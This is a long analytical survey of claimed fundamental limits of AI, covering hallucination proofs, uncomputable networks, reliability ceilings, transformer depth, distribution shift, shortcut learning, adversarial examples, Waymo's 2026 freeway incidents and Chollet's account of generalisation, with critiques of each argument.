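Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, describe five limits that they think scaling cannot remove. One is hallucination, in which a model produces fluent but false content. They offer several proofs that it is inevitable.

The first proof uses diagonalisation, a method from the mathematician Georg Cantor. All language models go in one numbered list and all questions in another. The correct answer to question 1 is defined as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model in the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

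This argument is valid, but "correct" here only means "different from one model's answer", which may be unrelated to anything people want to know. The correct answers are also computable, so some program outside the list gets every question right. The same argument would apply to a list of people instead of models.

Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model makes infinitely many errors. Their printed proof mistakenly matches question k with model k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so it proves only one wrong answer for each model. Going through the models in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on would fix this, because every model would then come up infinitely often.

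Another proof relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding for any program whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Suppose a language model answered every such question with yes or no and made only finitely many mistakes. Combining the model with a table of correct answers to the questions it got wrong would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So such a model must make infinitely many mistakes.

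The proof assumes that the model always answers yes or no. A model that may also answer "I don't know" can avoid mistakes by leaving some questions unanswered. Similarly, human programmers can tell that many particular programs will stop, but nobody knows a method that works for all of them.

The last of these proofs concerns facts without a pattern. Imagine a million records, each giving a person's name and whether they were born on an even-numbered day. A model can't work out one record from the others, so it has to see them all. Mohsin and colleagues put the number of training examples required, up to a constant, at

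(m/ε²) × ln(m/d)

where m is the number of facts, ε the acceptable error and d the acceptable risk of missing that target. For a million facts, with ε and d both at 1%, this comes to about 180 billion. That is far too many if the records contain no mistakes. Somebody who draws records at random, each equally likely, has at least a 99% chance of having seen every one after about 18 million draws.

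The basic point still holds after the correction, but people can't deduce strangers' birthdays either. They look them up, and a language model with a search tool can do the same. Mohsin and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination but argue that nothing eliminates it.

Their other four limits are about how today's models work:

- Models make poor use of very long inputs, partly because training rarely covers the later positions.
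- They complete familiar patterns where a problem calls for inference.
- When a search adds documents to the input, it adds noise along with the facts.
- In multimodal models, text dominates the training, so the visual features develop less well.

These may well be real weaknesses, but they depend on particular architectures and training methods, so they don't limit people or AI systems built differently. The paper suggests remedies, such as training schedules that cover more positions.

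### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can find

Classical theorems show that for any continuous function, some neural network can approximate it as closely as one likes, but training still has to find that network. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2021) proves that for some problems an accurate and stable network exists but no training algorithm can find it. A network is stable if small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output.

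They study problems like the one in an MRI scanner, which takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels. The scanner's software receives y = Ax + e, where x is the image, A describes how the scanner measures, e is noise and y is the list of measurements. It has to recover x. Many images fit the same measurements, so standard methods choose the one that minimises a formula favouring simple images. The theorem is about training a network to make that choice. For any whole number K of at least 3, there are classes of such problems in which

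- no algorithm can reliably train a network that is accurate to K digits, and a randomised algorithm succeeds with probability at most 1/2;
- some algorithm achieves K − 1 digits, but there is no limit to how much training data it may need;
- some algorithm achieves K − 2 digits with a single training example.

The key assumption is that the algorithm can read A and y to any finite number of decimal places, but never exactly. A much simpler problem than those in the paper shows why this matters. The task is to find x₁ and x₂ such that a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1 and |x₁| + |x₂| is as small as possible, where a₁ and a₂ are both very close to 1. If a₁ is slightly larger, the answer is close to (1, 0). If a₂ is slightly larger, it is close to (0, 1). When a₁ and a₂ agree in every decimal place the algorithm has checked, the next digit could still make either one larger. The algorithm has to stop and answer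 at some point, so it can do no better than toss a coin.

More computing power would not help, because it cannot supply the missing digits. The theorem in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* holds even for an imaginary machine that can solve the halting problem. Colbrook's slides, *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, give a numerical example with 8,000 training samples. In a class of problems built to prevent an accuracy of 0.001, two types of network both ended up about 0.003 from the true answer. Reducing the input error from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻³⁰ made no difference.

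A mathematician given the same rounded numbers would be stuck too. The work responds to a question from the mathematician Steve Smale's list of problems for the 21st century. As the University of Cambridge noted in its article about the theorem, the question concerned the limits of both human and machine intelligence.

The theorem is weak evidence for a ceiling. Depending on the class of problems, the barrier may lie at the third digit of accuracy or the hundredth, and the proof does not show that most practical problems belong to a bad class. Colbrook and colleagues also describe conditions, typical of MRI, under which an algorithm finds accurate and stable networks. But they warn of a trade-off between stability and accuracy. One network, trained on pictures of ellipses, was quite stable, but when they added a detail that was not in the training data, its output lost that detail almost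 entirely.

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) contains a related theorem about classifiers. For many simple problems, training a network with a fixed architecture produces one that is either inaccurate or unstable, although accurate and stable networks exist.

### Uncertainty that belongs to the task

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a separate limit for each task. Let X be the prompt and Y the desired output. The entropy H(Y) measures, in bits, how uncertain the output is before anyone reads the prompt. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of those bits that the prompt removes. The reliability ceiling is then

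R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Suppose that a bakery sells eight cakes equally often, which makes H(Y) 3 bits. The cakes come in two flavours, two sizes and two colours of icing. An order arrives that reads only "chocolate". This removes one bit, so R* is 1/3. The customer's file would settle the size. Nothing would settle the icing, because the guests disagree about which colour is nicer and there is no fact of the matter. Majumdar divides the gap in the same way:

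1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ

Here δᵣ is the share of the uncertainty that more context would remove, and δᵤ is the share that is inherent in the task. In the bakery example, each is 1/3. Reading the file raises the ceiling to 2/3, and no further information can raise it higher.

The proof uses the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing a message cannot add information to it. The ceiling is therefore the same for every architecture and model size, and for a baker who has only the order to go on. An experienced baker may do better, but only because remembering the customer gives her extra context.

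Majumdar classifies formal proofs and fully specified code as having no gap, factual questions and medical diagnosis as having a gap that context can in principle close, and creative writing as having a permanent gap. But the size of the permanent gap depends on what counts as the right output. For code, Majumdar treats all programs that pass the same tests as equivalent, since otherwise even the choice of variable names would lower the ceiling. If we treated all wedding speeches that delight the guests as equivalent, much of the gap would disappear there too, because a model can write a good speech without being able to predict which good speech somebody had in mind.

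Majumdar points out that on most writing benchmarks the best models have similar scores, well below the maximum, whereas the mathematics benchmarks on which they have similar scores are nearly solved. This fits the theory, but it would also fit a shared weakness that later models could overcome.

A second result is that longer outputs are more likely to fail. If each token has a probability of at least ε of ruining the output, an output of L tokens is acceptable with probability at most e^(−εL). With ε = 0.001, this limit is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. The calculation assumes that later text never repairs a mistake. Majumdar shows that a checker that corrects errors along the way can slow the decline, and expects this to work well for code but not for poetry, where the quality of a line depends on the lines after it. However, a language model can revise a finished draft,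 as poets do.

### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could supply them for any but small cases.

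The theorem is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future. She has perfect data, with as many pairs of a situation and a human response as she wants. She must find a program, below a given length, that picks human-like responses at least slightly more often than chance, but she doesn't have to succeed every time. The proof that she can't do this efficiently goes as follows.

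1. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. You can draw samples from a source, and you know that either some short, fast program predicts the source perfectly or no short program predicts it noticeably better than chance. You have to find out which.
2. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could run it on samples from the source and test the resulting program on new samples.
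3. If the program did better than chance, the source would be predictable, and if repeated attempts all failed, it almost certainly would not be.
4. You would then have a fast solution to a problem that has none, so the learning method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys" that resemble human thought on the surface.

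Guerzhoy locates the mistake in step 2. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work for human behaviour, but the proof applies it to any source that a fast program can generate. Human behaviour is much more orderly than an arbitrary source of this kind. Chess players' moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof shows only that no efficient method can learn every pattern that a fast program can produce, which computer scientists already knew.

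He also shows that the proof would rule out learning that is known to be possible. If we replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the proof implies that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour exactly and show that it is hard to learn even for a method with a suitable inductive bias. One possible argument is that people can carry out procedures, such as encryption, that are very hard to learn from their results alone. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for these, and that learning may become easier if the data include the written steps. He does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is feasible.

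Children are also a problem for the proof, since they learn to behave like people from far less data than Dr. Ingenia has. A defender could answer that children are born with a lot of structure that narrows down what they have to learn. But this structure is an inductive bias, and the proof gives no reason why an AI could not have a suitable one too.

### Systems that mathematics cannot model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith base their argument on the brain rather than on learning. As Rapaport (2023) describes it in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, they argue that engineering human-level intelligence requires emulating the brain in software, which in turn requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. They conclude that AGI is impossible because the brain is a complex system, and complex systems cannot be modelled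 in this way.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that complex systems resist modelling because averaging over time or space loses information, and because what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. They also argue that approximations fail because their errors grow exponentially. They count fluid turbulence among the simplest complex systems.

Rapaport grants that the brain is complex but objects that its complexity shows, at most, that existing mathematics can't model it. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the same kind of impossibility as in the halting problem, but they offer no comparable proof. They cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out new mathematics. Rapaport answers that physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have used the same argument to conclude that nobody would ever invent calculus.

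He also denies that AGI requires emulating the brain. It only has to get results within the range of human ability, which may take much less than a model of every cell. A self-driving car, for instance, needs a better safety record than human drivers, but not a mathematical proof that it will never crash.

Rapaport's strongest point is that people live in the same complex world and manage with very incomplete models of it, so complexity alone can't prevent an AI from doing the same. The book also claims, in support of its argument, that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Events have weakened that claim. Rapaport suggested in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already responded this way, though he distinguishes processing language from understanding it.

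### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Research on transformers has found a more specific limit and a way around it. Suppose a magician hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups 500 times. A spectator can follow the ball by updating its position after each swap. If a transformer is given the list of swaps and has to answer immediately, the information passes through the same number of layers, say 100, however long the list is. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but the number of steps that can build on one another is fixed.

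Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analyse how writing intermediate tokens, known as a chain of thought, before answering affects what a transformer can compute. The effect depends on how the number of these tokens grows with n, the length of the input.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a small class called TC⁰, which almost certainly excludes following the ball for any number of swaps |
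| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including following the ball |
| About n² | Also whether one can drive from one place to another in a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

In the proof, the written tokens record the computation's progress. By writing t tokens, a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a similar result by Li and colleagues for models that store numbers with a fixed number of digits.

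The limits on what transformers can do without a chain of thought depend on unproved conjectures in complexity theory that most experts believe. The results about what transformers can do with a chain of thought assume a slightly idealised transformer and show only that suitable weights exist, which training may not find. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that very long chains are likely to be impractical with a large model.

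These theorems give premise 3 some support, because widening a transformer's layers without adding more layers doesn't remove the limit. But the same model can overcome it by generating more text, a method developers have relied on heavily since 2024.

### The results side by side

| Result | Key assumption | Are humans bound too? | What it implies for a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No free lunch | Every possible rule is equally likely | Yes | Nothing, in a world with structure |
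| Diagonalisation (Mohsin and colleagues) | The correct answers are chosen to contradict the models | Yes | Every model errs somewhere, perhaps on questions that don't matter |
| Halting problem (Mohsin and colleagues) | The model must always answer yes or no | Yes, if human thought is computable | A limit for all computers, but not one below human ability |
| Facts without a pattern (Mohsin and colleagues) | No fact can be inferred from the others | Yes | A limit on what a model knows without looking it up |
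| Networks that no algorithm can find (Colbrook and colleagues) | The algorithm only gets approximate numbers | Yes | A limit on precision for some classes of problems |
| Reliability ceiling (Majumdar) | The model has only the prompt, and success means matching a target output | Yes, with the same prompt | A ceiling for each task, which depends on what counts as a right answer |
| Intractable learning (van Rooij and colleagues) | The data may come from any source that a fast program can generate | Yes, for arbitrary sources | Nothing, unless someone shows that human behaviour is such a hard case |
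| Complex systems (Landgrebe and Smith) | AGI needs a predictive model of the brain, and no new mathematics can provide one | People face the same complex world | Nothing proved |
| Fixed-depth transformers (Merrill and Sabharwal) | The model answers without intermediate steps | The theorem does not cover brains | A limit on immediate answers, which written steps largely remove |

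## Performance on data unlike the training data

The theorems so far do not establish how well a trained model handles cases from a new source. This depends largely on how the new source differs from the old one and on what the model has learned. The most careful studies are in image recognition, where researchers can change one thing at a time. Driverless cars provide further evidence from everyday use.

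### Three ways for a source to change

Each case consists of an input and a right answer, and a distribution shift can affect them in different ways. Sometimes only the inputs change. For example, a hospital might buy a program that finds tumours in pictures of tissue, but stain its tissue differently from the laboratories that supplied the training pictures. The stain changes how the pictures look but not the right answer for each piece of tissue.

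Sometimes new data differ from the training data only in how common each kind of example is. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets from real applications, including one for recognising land use in satellite pictures. The model tested on it was right about 55.3% of test pictures from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. If nine in ten pictures came from the Americas and the rest from Africa, its overall accuracy would be about 53%. With an even split, it would be about 44%.

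The correct answer for the same input can change too. Suppose a company trains a spam filter on its existing users' mail and gives it to a new user who writes a newsletter about advertising. She may want the messages that everyone else marks as spam. Similarly, a driver who moves from France to Britain finds roads that look much the same but has to drive on the other side.

### A bound for a new source

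Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known theorem about such changes. It concerns yes-or-no questions, such as whether a message is spam. If H is the set of rules that training could pick, then every rule h in H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

where

- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of cases that h gets wrong on the old source and on the new one (the "source" and "target" domains);
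- ½d is a distance between the inputs of the two sources. Take any two rules in H and find how often they disagree with each other on the old inputs and on the new ones. ½d is the largest difference between these two frequencies for any pair of rules;
- λ is the error on the old source plus the error on the new source of the single rule in H for which this sum is smallest.

For example, a filter is wrong about 2% of the old users' mail. The largest difference in disagreement is 5 percentage points, and the best single filter is wrong about 1% of the old mail and 2% of the new. The first filter's error on the new mail is then at most 2 + 5 + (1 + 2) = 10%.

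The proof compares h with the best single rule. On the new mail, h can be wrong only where the best rule is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the new mail at most ½d more often than on the old. On the old mail, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

In practice, λ and ½d are hard to estimate. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that estimating λ usually takes labelled examples from the new source, which developers often don't have. If λ is large because users disagree about what counts as spam, no rule that sees only the message can serve them all. A human assistant would make the same mistakes until someone told her what the new user wanted. Developers can estimate the distance without labels, but *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that this may be hard too, since it means finding the largest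 value over all pairs of rules.

Large neural networks pose a worse problem because they can fit any labels, as Zhang and colleagues showed with random labels. For any finite collection of old and new pictures, H therefore contains two networks that agree on every old picture and disagree on every new one. The estimated ½d is then 1, and the bound is vacuous because it allows an error of 100%.

Ben-David and colleagues also studied the case where developers have a few labelled examples from the new source. They worked out how much weight to give these examples, depending on how many there are and how much the sources differ. When the task was to judge whether a text is positive or negative, a suitable weighting of the two sources did better than using either source alone or weighting all examples equally.

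### Learning the grass instead of the cow

A model can pass every test on data from the same source as its training data and still have learned the wrong rule. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule a shortcut if it does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Their best-known example is a network that recognises cows by the grass around them. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this could happen.

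1. A developer collects 1,000 photographs, half of them with a cow. Of the 500 cows, 475 stand on grass. Only 25 of the other 500 pictures show grass.
2. Gradient descent moves the network towards anything that reduces the loss. "Grass means cow" is right for 95% of the pictures, and a patch of green is easier to detect than an animal that may face any direction.
3. The developer tests the network on new photographs from the same source. The cows there stand on grass just as often, so the rule scores about 95% again, and no generalisation gap warns her.
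4. Somebody photographs a cow on a beach. The network finds no grass and reports no cow.

Real networks have made this mistake. Geirhos and colleagues also mention one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) describes a similar failure in driving, where networks that learn by imitating a driver often repeat their last action, which is usually right, instead of responding to the new view of the road.

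Unlike an overfitted rule, a shortcut still works on new examples from the same source as the training data. Shortcuts also suggest a correction to premise 2, which attributes the faults to fitting a finite sample, because ambiguous data can cause them however large the sample is. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. When the shapes appeared elsewhere, the network did no better than guessing. A million more pictures of the same kind would not have helped, because shape and position both predicted the answer perfectly and nothing in the data favoured shape. A larger sample can help if the data include exceptions, like the 50 unusual pictures in the cow example, because it contains more of them and relying on grass raises the network's training loss.

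When two rules both fit the training data, the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. A bias towards simple solutions protects large networks from overfitting, but it can do harm here because the shortcut is often the simpler rule. A different bias can help. For example, Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from using position to tell stars from moons.

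In "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (2020), Robert Geirhos and colleagues doubted that much larger datasets would get rid of shortcuts, because systematic coincidences persist in large datasets too. They noted that animals and people also take shortcuts. Rats once seemed to tell the colours of a maze's walls apart, but researchers found that they were smelling the paint. Shortcut learning therefore can't by itself show that machines must stop short of human ability, although people seem to rely much less on the background to recognise objects than machines do.

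### How much accuracy image models lose

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of a small, unintended change in test data. Developers had used ImageNet's standard test for almost ten years and might have tuned their models to its particular pictures. The team built a second test, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

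Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss that the team compared to five years of progress. The newest models tended to lose slightly less than the others, whereas they should have lost the most if tuning had been the cause. The ranking hardly changed, and a model's new accuracy was about 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points. The team attributed the drop to a barely noticeable difference in how people chose the photographs, which made the new ones slightly harder. When the team used only the easiest candidates, the models got almost exactly their old scores.

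For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected photographs of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and camera angles, so that models could not rely on the settings and views in which each object usually appears. Models performed 40–45% worse on these photographs than on other tests.

On all ten WILDS datasets, models with standard training did substantially worse on data unlike their training data, and methods designed for such shifts did not close the gap. But Koh and colleagues had chosen the datasets partly because performance dropped on them. They left out several realistic shifts that made no appreciable difference, including recognising objects on the road in new places and judging reviews written by new users. WILDS therefore shows that large drops in performance occur in real applications, but not how common they are.

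In the most systematic study, *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. On a suitably stretched scale, the results lay almost exactly on a straight line. The fit had an R² of 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite pictures from later years, where 1 would be perfect. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives a new picture the label of the most similar training pictures, fell on the same lines as deep networks. Using a larger model, training for longer or adding data from the same source changed both accuracies but kept the model on the line.

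This result only partly supports the critics' argument. The drop in performance on unfamiliar data persisted, but models that improved on familiar data also improved on unfamiliar data, so the weakness did not stop progress there.

The pattern has exceptions. On pictures of tissue from a new hospital, models that were 95% accurate at the old hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. A developer therefore can't tell from the old test how well a model will do at a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled data combined with many irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data.

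### Had CLIP seen it all before?

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions using 400 million examples from the web. CLIP did far better on unfamiliar test sets than earlier models. One such test set, ImageNet-Sketch, consists of drawings of the kinds of objects photographed in ImageNet. A network trained on ImageNet that gets 68% of the photographs right should get about 14% of the sketches right. A version of CLIP with the same accuracy on photographs got about 50% of the sketches right.

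The web is full of drawings, so CLIP may do well on sketches because it saw similar pictures in training. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They removed every training picture that resembled a test sketch more closely than anything in ImageNet did, about 8.3 million of 200 million pictures. When they retrained CLIP from scratch on the rest, it still scored 44.8% on the sketches. They concluded that close matches explained little of its success.

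A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, challenged this conclusion. The first study had removed look-alikes of particular sketches, but at least 11 million other drawings, paintings and graphics remained in the training data. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the training data might have included no similar dog but thousands of sketched cats. For the new study, the researchers labelled thousands of pictures by hand and trained a classifier to separate photographs from "renditions" such as sketches and paintings. They then trained CLIP on several sets of 57 million pictures.

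| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions, such as drawings, when its training data contained none. The relative loss was about the same whether the team used 4 million photographs or 57 million, so more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. Within this range, premise 3 therefore holds for data from a single narrow source.

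The same experiments also suggest that adding some of the unfamiliar data to the training set can help. The more photographs a model had been trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Developers can often deal with an unfamiliar kind of data this way, since it is then no longer out of distribution. The method works only for kinds of data that somebody has thought of and can collect, and rare concepts may need many examples.

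The 2024 study used a small version of CLIP. The researchers expect the result to hold for larger models, but this is hard to test because the training data of today's multimodal models includes almost every style of picture. They write that research on generalising between domains "mostly came to a halt" when models began to train on such broad data. A current model that does well on an old robustness test may have learned more general features or simply have seen more kinds of picture. Tests made of new tasks, such as ARC-AGI, are one way to avoid this problem.

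### Changes too small to see

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model fail. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet shows a picture of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon after such a change. The attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the score for "gibbon", whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on fixed pictures.

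A simplified calculation shows why tiny changes can be enough. A typical ImageNet picture has 150,528 numbers. Suppose the gibbon score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with each weight either +0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker changes each number by 0.005 in whichever direction raises the score, the score goes up by about 7.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.02.

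Adversarial examples show that networks rely on features that people don't use. Geirhos and colleagues describe fine patterns, almost invisible to people, that predict the right label in ordinary data. Such a pattern is a shortcut, and an attacker can change it without changing what the image shows. Accidental changes rarely alter these patterns as an attacker would, so adversarial examples reveal little about a model's average performance. They matter more for security, and as evidence that a network may reach a correct answer for very different reasons than a person would.

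More training data does not automatically remove such failures. ImageNet-A is a collection of unaltered photographs that researchers chose because they were difficult for an older network. OpenAI's original CLIP model was trained on 400 million examples, but the 2023 study of CLIP lists its accuracy as 31.4% on these photographs, compared with 63.4% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Because the photographs are unaltered, this result is only indirect evidence about deliberate attacks.

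More computation at run time could also help by letting a system check its first classification of an animal against the animal's outline or a second picture. But an attacker who knows about these checks can look for a change to the image that gets past them too, so a fair test has to use attacks aimed at the whole system.

### Do networks only interpolate?

Chollet shares Marcus's view that networks do well only near their training examples. He calls this local generalisation and explains it as interpolation, or filling in between known points. Whether they are right depends on what counts as being between known points.

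Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a standard geometric definition of interpolation and extrapolation. A new case counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training examples, and as extrapolation if it lies outside. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the examples. For dots on paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

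When each case involves many measurements, almost every new case falls outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest convex shape containing all the training examples. Suppose an estate agent has data on 1,000 houses. The chance that the next house is larger or smaller than all of them is 2 in 1,001. If she records 1,000 unrelated measurements for each house, the chance that a new one stays within the known range on every measurement is only about 14%. The chance that it falls inside the convex hull is lower still, because the hull covers only part of that range. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that this happens because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its boundary.

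For examples spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, interpolation (a new example falling inside the convex hull of the training examples) becomes likely only with more than about 2^(d/2)/d training examples. With d = 100, that is about 11 trillion. Interpolation also becomes rare when pictures are represented by features a network has learned instead of raw pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested a network that computes 512 features for each picture. With 10 of those features chosen at random, 90% of ImageNet's test pictures lay inside the convex hull of the training pictures. With 30 features, 1% did. Networks still classify pictures outside the hull well, so lying outside it can't be what makes them fail.

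The claim that networks only interpolate is therefore false if taken literally. But Marcus's worry doesn't depend on convex hulls, because a new photograph of a cow in a field lies outside the hull and still looks much like thousands of training pictures. *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes the extrapolation in image classification as "significant yet limited".

The critics have no agreed measure of how far a case is from the training data. Without one, they can call a case near whenever the model succeeds and far whenever it fails, so no result could count against their claim. The 2024 experiment with CLIP avoids this problem because the team separated photographs from renditions without regard to how the retrained models performed. Those models did much worse on renditions, but their accuracy of 17.8% was still far above guessing among hundreds of possible labels.

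A model can sometimes extrapolate with a guarantee. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, study a class of extremely smooth functions that is common in physics and engineering. The training inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the test inputs come from a larger range. If the function is smooth enough for the size of that range, the largest error anywhere in it shrinks towards zero as the number of training examples grows, apart from the effect of noise. This is true even if every test input lies outside the training range. In their experiments, neural networks that predicted the weight of an aircraft wing or the flow of a fluid improved on distant cases as they got more training data, though more slowly than on familiar ones.

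The theorem rules out the strong version of premise 2, which says that a model fitted to a sample can never be reliable far from it. To be reliable there, the model needs some regularity that continues beyond the sample and a bias that lets it learn that regularity. However, the theorem does not cover a label that jumps from "cow" to "no cow", and the networks are very different from today's large models.

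### Driverless cars in 2026

In *Breaking news*, Marcus said outliers were the reason driverless cars are "still just demos". Driverless cars are no longer just demos. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, gives more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. By those figures, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse.

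The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, also found that Waymo's robotaxis crashed much less often than human drivers. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The difference varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception. This variation may not come from distribution shift, because streets and human drivers also differ between cities.

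Outliers still cause problems, however. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, finding that they pose an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

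Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction, a nationwide pause and corrective changes. Freeway rides resumed gradually from late July, but the cars still drove into construction zones. The changes may have dealt with particular layouts of cones and signs without teaching the cars to recognise a closed road in general. An out-of-date map or a fault in the planning software could also have caused the incidents, so they are only suggestive evidence of poor generalisation.

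The crash statistics and the ban are compatible, for the same reason that a driver can fail on ice and still have a very low average error. Construction closures make up a small share of all miles, and these failures caused no crashes, so they don't appear in the crash statistics. Bryan Reimer, who studied automated vehicles at MIT, gave Sataua two more reasons for caution. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so older miles may not describe today's cars, and remote staff can step in when a car has a problem. Such help can also let a company work around a weakness before anyone has fixed it.

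Marcus was right that unusual situations would keep causing trouble. They halted Waymo's freeway service for the second time in a year, while its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets.

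## New kinds of task and learning from few examples

Driving on a freeway with a construction closure and recognising a dog in a sketch are unusual cases of familiar tasks. Critics also make a more serious charge, that today's AI can't handle new kinds of task, or needs far more examples than a person to learn them. Chollet built a theory of intelligence around this charge, and then a series of tests. By late 2026, AI systems had scored close to perfect on the newest test, at least under favourable conditions.

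### Local, broad and extreme generalisation

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, sorts systems by how unfamiliar a situation can be before they fail.

- Local generalisation means handling new cases from a known distribution after many examples. A program that tells new photographs of cats from new photographs of dogs does this.
- Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the designers did not foresee. One of his examples is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee.
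- Extreme generalisation means coping with entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything met before. Humans, and possibly some other animals, were his only examples.

A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game doesn't generalise at all, because nothing in the game can surprise it.

Chollet also distinguishes between what is new to a system and what is new to its developers. If a programmer studies a hundred types of puzzle and writes a rule for each, her program can solve puzzles it has never processed, but only because she worked out how. A test of the program's own ability therefore needs tasks that are new to both her and the program. In 2019 he thought even the most advanced AI fell short of broad generalisation.

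### Intelligence as efficient learning

Most tests measure skill. Chollet objects that developers can produce any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that she is good at learning, since nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer this about a chess program, because its skill may come from either of these sources.

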